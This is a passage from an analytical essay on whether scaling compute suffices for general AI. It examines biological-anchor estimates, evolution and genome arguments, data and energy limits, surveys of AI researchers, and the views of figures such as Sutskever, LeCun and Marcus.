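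*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which Ahuja and Schmidt published as an unpolished draft, provides a separate check by converting the sunlight that reached the Earth into FLOP. It gets at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the energy supply alone would allow a far higher total. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If all of it had powered 20-watt brains performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds would be nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The paper's limit therefore holds only if less than a millionth of the sunlight powered computation at the brain's efficiency, which may well be true but is an assumption about biology.

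### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the whole comparison. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his case as a series of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec. In a 1988 book, Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive.

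According to Yudkowsky, when general intelligence arrives depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Only the first has been graphed. Biology gives just one data point about the third, and it comes from a method completely unlike anything engineers use.

He compares the argument to one about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general intelligence for the year when computers first had 20 watts of power, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and a prediction based on compute seems less absurd only because people know less about that difference. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, for example, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel, while a chip can perform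 a billion steps one after another. Serial steps can imitate parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible, so he is confident that a skilled designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain.

*Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for uncertainty in both directions, because human designers might do better than blind chance but many biological processes are still far beyond human technology.

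Yudkowsky's argument is strong against using biology to predict when general intelligence will arrive. It is weaker against using biology to set an upper limit on the compute needed, because if a method worked once with a given amount of compute, no more than that is needed, provided that people can reproduce the method. His second factor, knowledge, is another name for guidance. If he is right, the compute needed for general intelligence falls as people learn what to build.

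### How the estimates look in 2026

Cotra's forecast combined these figures with growth in computing and put the most likely arrival in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that she had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but had underestimated algorithmic progress. Relying mainly on a study of image classifiers, she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the gain at 200%. Combined with compute growth of 3.6 times a year, that gives total growth of 10.7 times a year, compared with the roughly 3.6 times she had expected.

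The forecast therefore failed mainly on the part that depends on human ideas and better data. Alexander thinks the method worked and one input was wrong, but Yudkowsky's supporters disagree. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that test-time compute is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. It says GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

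Matching a brain's lifetime of computation was not enough to produce general intelligence with the methods of 2023. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times Cotra's estimate of that lifetime total, and GPT-4 still failed at long multiplication and simple visual puzzles.

Training neural networks has taken far less compute than evolution did. Cotra calculated that AlphaStar's training took less compute than animal brains performed in one second, so if training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons. xAI's Grok 4, trained in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. That equals about 50 seconds of evolution. However, the comparison makes training look more efficient than it is, because AlphaStar learned partly from human games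 and Grok from human text, and the training figures exclude the compute evolution used to produce the brains behind that data.

### Only successful planets have anyone to ask

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a further problem in 2012. Anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in 10³⁰, a large enough universe will contain intelligent beings whose history looks like ours. They would be wrong to conclude from that history that intelligence evolves easily.

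Cotra's upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP is the compute for one successful attempt, so it is too low if most attempts fail. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the expected compute per success is 10⁴⁷ FLOP, and at one in 10³⁰ it is 10⁷¹.

Whether evolution's success on Earth is good evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve depends on a dispute in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence. Under one rule, a theory becomes more probable in proportion to how many observers it predicts, so human existence favours theories in which intelligence evolves often. Under a rival rule, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from whatever observers exist. Theories that predict a few thinking species and theories that predict billions then explain human existence about equally well, so evolution's success on Earth is very weak evidence that success was likely.

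Evidence from other clever animals largely avoids this problem, because human existence required intelligence to evolve only in the human line. Octopuses solve puzzles and crows make tools, and their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Shulman and Bostrom use such cases, as Moravec did in 1976, to argue that the step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not a fluke.

Comparing octopuses with humans can't show how much luck was involved in steps that came before their last common ancestor, including the origin of life and of the neuron. This matters less for machines, because engineers already have artificial neurons. The lack of evidence about the last step, to full language and science, is more worrying. Only one surviving lineage has taken that step, so parallel evolution can't show how much luck it required.

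### Whether evolution was brute force

If natural selection is mindless trial and error, its success seems to support the strong scaling claim. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen disputes that description in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. He thinks that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very rich search with very rich feedback, and that people have few such ideas.

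A reader of one of his earlier essays had argued the opposite. The reader wrote that evolution is an extremely dumb process, heavily constrained by biology, and still overcame every obstacle to general intelligence. The reader concluded that the number of obstacles must be limited and that human designers should overcome them much faster. Evolution also produced general intelligence without philosophy, so building it may not require deep new theories.

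Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution was inefficient but denied that it was brute force. He replied that it uses many design ideas, stored in genomes and ecosystems, and searches along many dimensions at once. Simulating the whole process would take an infeasible amount of compute, but simplifying it may remove the dimensions along which the important discoveries lay.

Sexual reproduction is a good example of such an idea because it lets useful mutations from two parents meet in one child. Another example is the set of genes that lays out an animal's body in segments, which lets a small mutation add a working segment instead of a random lump. Both evolved, and both changed which designs arose next. Other species also provide a curriculum, because predators and prey get harder to outwit as they improve.

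The size of program space supports Benson-Tilsen here. Even if each of the 10⁴¹ FLOP had tested a whole design, blind search could have tried every design only up to a length of about 136 bits, while the human genome has six billion bits. Nearly all of evolution's success must have come from guided search, mostly from keeping designs that partly worked and building on them.

The guidance in evolution's search is a problem for the sceptic too, because no person supplied it. It arose from heredity, competition and time, which shows that a search can develop its own guidance. But this doesn't show that compute is what is in short supply. A developer with more processors still has to build a test, whereas evolution had a whole planet that tested every animal on everything that mattered for survival.

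Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen's opponent in the debate, doubts that engineers need all the missing ideas in advance. They can fix one weakness at a time and try again after each failure, much as natural selection did. But his argument depends on each fix producing a visible improvement, a condition that parity fails to meet.

### What the genome can hold

Zoologists and AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of the mind evolution builds in. Jake Cannell argued in a 2015 essay that the brain is a universal learning machine. On his view, the genome specifies a general network, a learning rule and some simple drives, and experience supplies nearly everything else. He relied partly on experiments in which neuroscientists rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as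 cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with that region. In people born blind, much of the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome sets up, and that learning in an animal's lifetime mainly adjusts this wiring. For example, spiders can hunt soon after hatching and foals walk within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. On this view, what AI researchers call learning corresponds to two processes in animals, a slow one across generations and a fast one within a lifetime.

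The size of the genome limits both theories. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so listing them at even one bit each would take about 17,000 times that space. A nematode's genome, by contrast, could easily hold a complete list of the 7,500 synapses connecting its roughly 300 neurons, which takes around 130,000 bits.

Human genes therefore can't specify the brain connection by connection. They can encode rules, such as which types of cell should connect and how densely. Zador calls this limit a genomic bottleneck and considers it an advantage, because it restricts inherited wiring to what fairly simple, general rules can produce.

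At six billion bits, the genome is too small to specify an adult's knowledge, but it has plenty of room for innate structure. Its capacity is six times Turing's guess for a whole conversational program, and over two million times the 2,240 bits of code in the vision model that Goldblum and colleagues cite. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but if even 0.1% of it shaped how people learn, that would be six million bits.

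The ferret results don't settle the question either. The animals' rewired cortex could process vision, but its map of line directions was less orderly than a normal one. General learning therefore produced most of the ability, but something built-in seems to have been missing.

If Cannell is right, the lifetime estimate is close to the compute a mind actually requires, and engineers mainly need a good learning rule. In Zador's view, a lifetime of learning resembles fine-tuning, and most of the required compute is in the evolutionary estimate.

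One of Cotra's interpretations falls between the two, at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. It assumes a model with ten times the brain's computing power but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Cotra doubted it because mice have genomes of nearly the same size, and because the same reasoning implies that a model that learns new games as well as a person would have cost about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Nobody had trained such a model. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games quickly, but only after pretraining of unknown cost, so it doesn't resolve Cotra's doubt.

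### LeCun's comparison of a child and a language model

LeCun argues that the missing ingredient is a different kind of data. In an interview that ITHome reported in November 2026, he compared a language model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The optic nerves carry around two megabytes a second, which makes about 115 terabytes.
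- A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes.

A small child has therefore taken in at least as many bytes through the eyes as the model has from text, which would take a person thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know.

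The calculation is sound within its limits. It corrects the common impression that language models have seen vastly more data than any person, and it partly weakens LeCun's own objection about teenage drivers. The impression is right if we count only words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, so 20 trillion tokens is about 200,000 times as much.

Bytes, however, are a poor measure of how much a learner can use. Most of what the eye sends the brain repeats what it sent a moment earlier, while a page of text condenses someone's thinking. Even within vision, an hour of watching a mechanic fix an engine teaches more than an hour of staring at a wall, although both carry similar numbers of bytes.

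People who have been blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they learn language, mathematics and everything else that general intelligence requires. General intelligence therefore can't depend on having that much visual data. LeCun could still be right that text isn't enough, because blind people have plenty of contact with the physical world through touch and hearing.

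How the data arrives may matter more. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to judge depth and place its paws, and the passenger at first did not. A child acts, sees what happens and chooses what to look at next, and neither text nor recorded video allows that.

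Language models can also learn more from a given amount of text than they usually do. In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a child gets. With changes to the design and repeated passes over the data, transformers reached roughly GPT-2's level. That is far from general intelligence, but it suggests that language models need so much data partly because of how they are trained.

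Even if LeCun's argument is right, it counts only against scaling on text, and developers already train on video too. If video also turned out not to be enough without a new kind of network, that would count against the strong claim. LeCun believes this is the case, but his calculation doesn't address it.

### How far the supply of compute can grow

Epoch AI has found that the compute used for the largest training runs grows nearly fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth at that rate would reach Cotra's medians in the following times:

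| What Cotra's estimate is based on | Median FLOP | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, raised a thousandfold | 10²⁷ | Less than 1 |
| Brain-sized network, half-minute horizon | 10³¹ | 6 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10 |
| Brain-sized network, nine-hour horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 11 |
| Brain-sized network, one-year horizon | 10³⁸ | 16 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 20 |

Twenty years is surprisingly soon for a number as large as 10⁴¹. Several things are likely to end the trend before then.

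Text is the first input to run short. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun's figure for nearly all public text is much lower, at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend would reach in two and a half years. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would need about two million times that much text. After the first few years, extra compute therefore has to go into other data, such as video, simulations and the model's own attempts at problems. To use those attempts, somebody has to provide a way to tell good ones from bad.

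Epoch AI projected in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. Chip production, which depends on advanced packaging and fast memory, would allow roughly 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Current chips perform roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 23 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large nuclear reactors. Chips four times as efficient would reduce this to about six gigawatts.

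The evolutionary figure is far larger. At the efficiency of current chips, that much computation would use about as much electricity as the world generates in a billion years. Chips as efficient as Cotra estimates the brain to be would cut that to around 20 million years.

Cost would limit training runs sooner than the table suggests. The best chips of 2025 delivered about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar by Epoch AI's estimate, and this improves by roughly a quarter each year. Growing compute fivefold each year therefore requires spending to grow about fourfold each year. A run on Grok 4's scale costs at least $120 million in computing alone, so after ten years of such growth a single run would cost as much as the world produces in a year. That run would use about 5 × 10³³ FLOP, which is enough to meet the half-minute horizon and genome estimates, but the evolution estimate is 20 million times higher.

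Better algorithms could make up part of the difference, because all of Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020. Holden Karnofsky writes on his blog Cold Takes that if models keep getting larger and more efficient at the rates she assumed, even the high-end figures will probably become affordable this century. At the faster combined rate of 10.7 times a year, training would reach the evolutionary figure in 14 years. But more than 40% of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better algorithms and data, and the part that comes from hardware faces the same limits on power and money. Anyone who expects general intelligence from compute that people can actually buy is therefore assuming that training can take many millions of times less compute than evolution did.

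## What AI researchers believe and why they disagree

No experiment can yet show how much compute general intelligence requires, so both sides of the scaling debate appeal to experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the central disagreement in forecasts of general intelligence is arguably whether scaling is enough.

### Surveys

The most direct evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general intelligence. The survey had 475 participants and accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers. About 67% of participants worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Around 20% were students.

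The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If only 31% answered the question on scaling, 76% of them would be about 112 people. People with strong opinions on a topic are also probably more likely to answer questions about it.

"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the respondents seem to have rejected a fairly broad version of scaling. But the phrase is ambiguous. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, during the AAAI study, and respondents may have differed on whether such models counted as a current approach. Respondents who think one idea is missing would also give the same answer as those who think dozens are.

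The questions on reasoning had a similar problem. Of the respondents, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. It isn't clear how to calculate the share of symbolic techniques in GPT-6 Astra, a neural network that wrote its own logical rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Many researchers who doubt scaling still expect general intelligence. In another survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of researchers said AI research will inevitably lead to general intelligence, and 24% disagreed. If both samples held the same views, at least 27% of researchers must believe that general intelligence is coming but that scaling up current approaches probably won't produce it.

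These surveys predate all the results of 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says that the latest report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concludes that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Epoch AI's capabilities index was still rising in September, which is compatible with that conclusion if the limits are mainly financial. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result tells us little about whether they think scaling is enough, because a researcher could want a slowdown either because they expect scaling to succeed or because they fear a sudden new discovery.

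### What prominent researchers have said

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling. He worked on AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and co-founded OpenAI. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research is becoming the priority again, "just with big computers". Pretraining was a low-risk investment for companies because more compute and data reliably produced a better model, but the data is finite. Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He therefore accepts the weak scaling claim and rejects the strong one.

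Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He has since left Meta, and in November 2026 he still argued that text alone can't be enough.

Gary Marcus believes that the industry is coming round to his view that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that researchers will find a new architecture as big an advance on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM. Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build general intelligence.

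But Altman's bet doesn't imply that a new architecture is necessary. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that by 2023 an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute as a transformer to perform equally well. At the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI has measured, a developer without the transformer could in principle make up that difference in three to four years. The bet would support Marcus only if the new architecture could do something that the transformer can't do with any attainable amount of compute.

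Executives at the leading companies are more optimistic. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on general intelligence and expected it within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. *AGI, ASI, A*I* collects earlier remarks by other leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that just the pace of improvement in capabilities suggested general intelligence by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said about half of its effort went into scaling. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "it's hard to know what we need".

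### When a new technique counts as scaling

Some of these disagreements are about the word "scaling". Sutskever first describes the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning as a shift from one type of scaling to another. He then says he "wouldn't even call it scaling", because what matters to him is whether a company has found a more productive use for its compute. He admits that the distinction becomes "a little bit ambiguous".

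A new pretraining run looks like plain scaling from outside, but Brockman said that the one for a new OpenAI model, codenamed Spud, contained perhaps two years' worth of research. *Position* (2026) recommends AI agents as a way past the limits of "monolithic scaling", although those agents use large models that are themselves products of scaling. Even the optimists described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* expect "incremental architectural improvements along the way".

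The five sources of guidance are network design, gradients, human-made data, automatic checkers and human steering. Nearly everyone in the debate takes gradients for granted. Their remarks suggest that they differ on the rest roughly as follows:

| Speaker | Guidance that seems to count as part of scaling | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton (2019) | General methods of search and learning, without built-in human knowledge | Agents that make their own discoveries |
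| LeCun | Current language-model designs and human text | A different kind of network that learns from the physical world |
| Marcus | Current network designs and more data | Symbolic models of the world |
| Sutskever | A fixed recipe for pretraining on human text, and perhaps checkers | A way to generalise as well as people do |
| Brockman | All five, including years of further research | Some remaining progress of the same kind |
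| Amodei | All five, since he extrapolates from the whole trend | Perhaps nothing beyond what sustains the trend |

Sutskever and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Sutskever denies that repeating one recipe on a larger scale will be enough. Amodei extrapolates from a trend that already includes changes of recipe, such as the introduction of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. If researchers keep finding better recipes, both could be right. People who agree completely about how OpenAI trained o3 can still disagree about whether its results are a success for scaling or proof that scaling needed a new idea.

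### Disagreements that remain

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Perhaps the most important is whether training on many tasks produces a general ability to learn or people have to keep adding tasks for each new skill. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He contrasts this student with one who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

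Ilya Sutskever suspects that companies design training tasks to resemble the tests they want to do well on, which could explain why a model can score well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models have had a limited economic effect because they lack important abilities, not because new technology spreads slowly. He thinks that if models were like human workers, companies would adopt them very quickly, since they could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. An optimist can accept that models lack these abilities but expect a wider range of training tasks to supply them. The test is whether the human effort needed for each new skill falls as models grow.

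Researchers also disagree about why people learn so efficiently. Evolution may have prepared humans for seeing and moving, but Sutskever points out that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just inherited knowledge. His argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because mathematics may rely on older abilities such as language and a sense of quantity. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, part of the human advantage would come from compute, and Cotra's estimates based on the brain would be too low.

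Sutskever also questions whether general intelligence is the right goal. He points out that people don't know how to do most jobs and have to learn them. He wants to build a system that resembles a very able 15-year-old who could learn any job, rather than an expert in all of them. A model that already performs well at most jobs but learns new ones slowly would fall short of that standard, though someone who cares mainly about economic effects might consider it a success.

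### How quickly a missing idea might arrive

Scott Alexander argues that the answer may matter less for timing than sceptics assume. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become generally intelligent, and asks how long researchers would need to find whatever could. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If *T* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, one version of the rule gives

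chance of waiting more than another *t* years = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

The transformer appeared nine years ago. Estimating from that interval alone gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same method then gives a 25% chance of a similar advance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. He thinks progress will probably be faster, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will increasingly help them.

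The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years, and that the next one on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48. The result depends on how big the missing idea is. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes chain of thought and test-time compute in 2024. If an advance of that size is enough, the rule gives a 25% chance of finding it within eight months. If researchers need something as fundamental as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, reaching a 25% chance takes more than 20 years. Sceptics and optimists disagree about the size of the missing idea, so the rule can't resolve their dispute. Even an advance as large as the transformer might not be the one that general intelligence requires.

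Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to risk money on a new approach while the present one keeps improving. If that improvement stopped, he argues, they would try the proposals they already have, and they could train whichever one worked at full scale almost immediately because they would already own the computers. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up.

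Sutskever's figures on hardware support part of this argument. AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Researchers can therefore show that a new idea works without much compute. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support his objection, because the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models. A company with 50 promising ideas may be unable to tell which one will scale without spending a lot on each.

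*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a more pessimistic possibility, that current systems also cannot invent the designs that would replace them. This is less plausible in mathematics, because Claude supplied at least some of the new arguments in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But no tool like the proof checker Lean can verify a new learning method, and testing one can require an expensive training run.

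The need for a new idea isn't necessarily reassuring. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has an undiscovered and fairly simple core, and that the human brain proves it exists. He finds this terrifying, partly because of what it implies for testing and supervising AI. He and Alexander both deny that general intelligence must be far away if language models aren't enough. Neither argument supports the strong scaling claim, however, because a new idea would count as guidance even if someone found it next year.

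### How much weight expert opinion deserves

Unclear definitions make many of the forecasts hard to compare. According to R&D World, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that general intelligence already exists, defining it as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build a company like Nvidia. A sceptic could agree with both of his judgements about what agents can do and still deny that general intelligence exists.

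Money is at stake on both sides. Fortune notes that predictions of imminent general intelligence help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and energy. Nvidia alone accounted for over 15% of the gains in US shares in 2025, according to Constantin. Prominent sceptics have companies too. Sutskever's has raised $3 billion, and outsiders can't check his ideas about generalisation because he wouldn't describe them in public. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes others who have left leading AI companies to build alternatives. Academics, who made up most of AAAI's sample, rarely have enough compute to train the largest models, and their research would matter less if scaling were sufficient.

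Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve somewhat more weight. LeCun criticised the scaling of language models while working for a company that was building them. Sutskever conceded that scaling would keep producing improvements, although his company depends on the value of a different approach.

Past predictions about method are a reason for caution. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports in a version posted online much later. Respondents could choose several:

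| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that were still completely unknown | 32.5% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets produced most of the progress in the decade after the survey, yet each was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents. The experts' answers were spread over many approaches, so they were mostly unsure rather than confidently wrong. A similar survey today may be no better at identifying the approach that will succeed.

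Individual forecasters have also struggled. Amodei's earliest date, 2026, is almost over and no system meets the definition of general intelligence used here, although he said only that one could arrive by then. Marcus says that for 25 years people have promised him a solution next year "with a little bit more data". His own claim that scaling would not lead to general intelligence "and it hasn't" is correct so far, but that doesn't rule out later success. François Chollet, another sceptic, soon revised his 2024 verdict that language models were a dead end.
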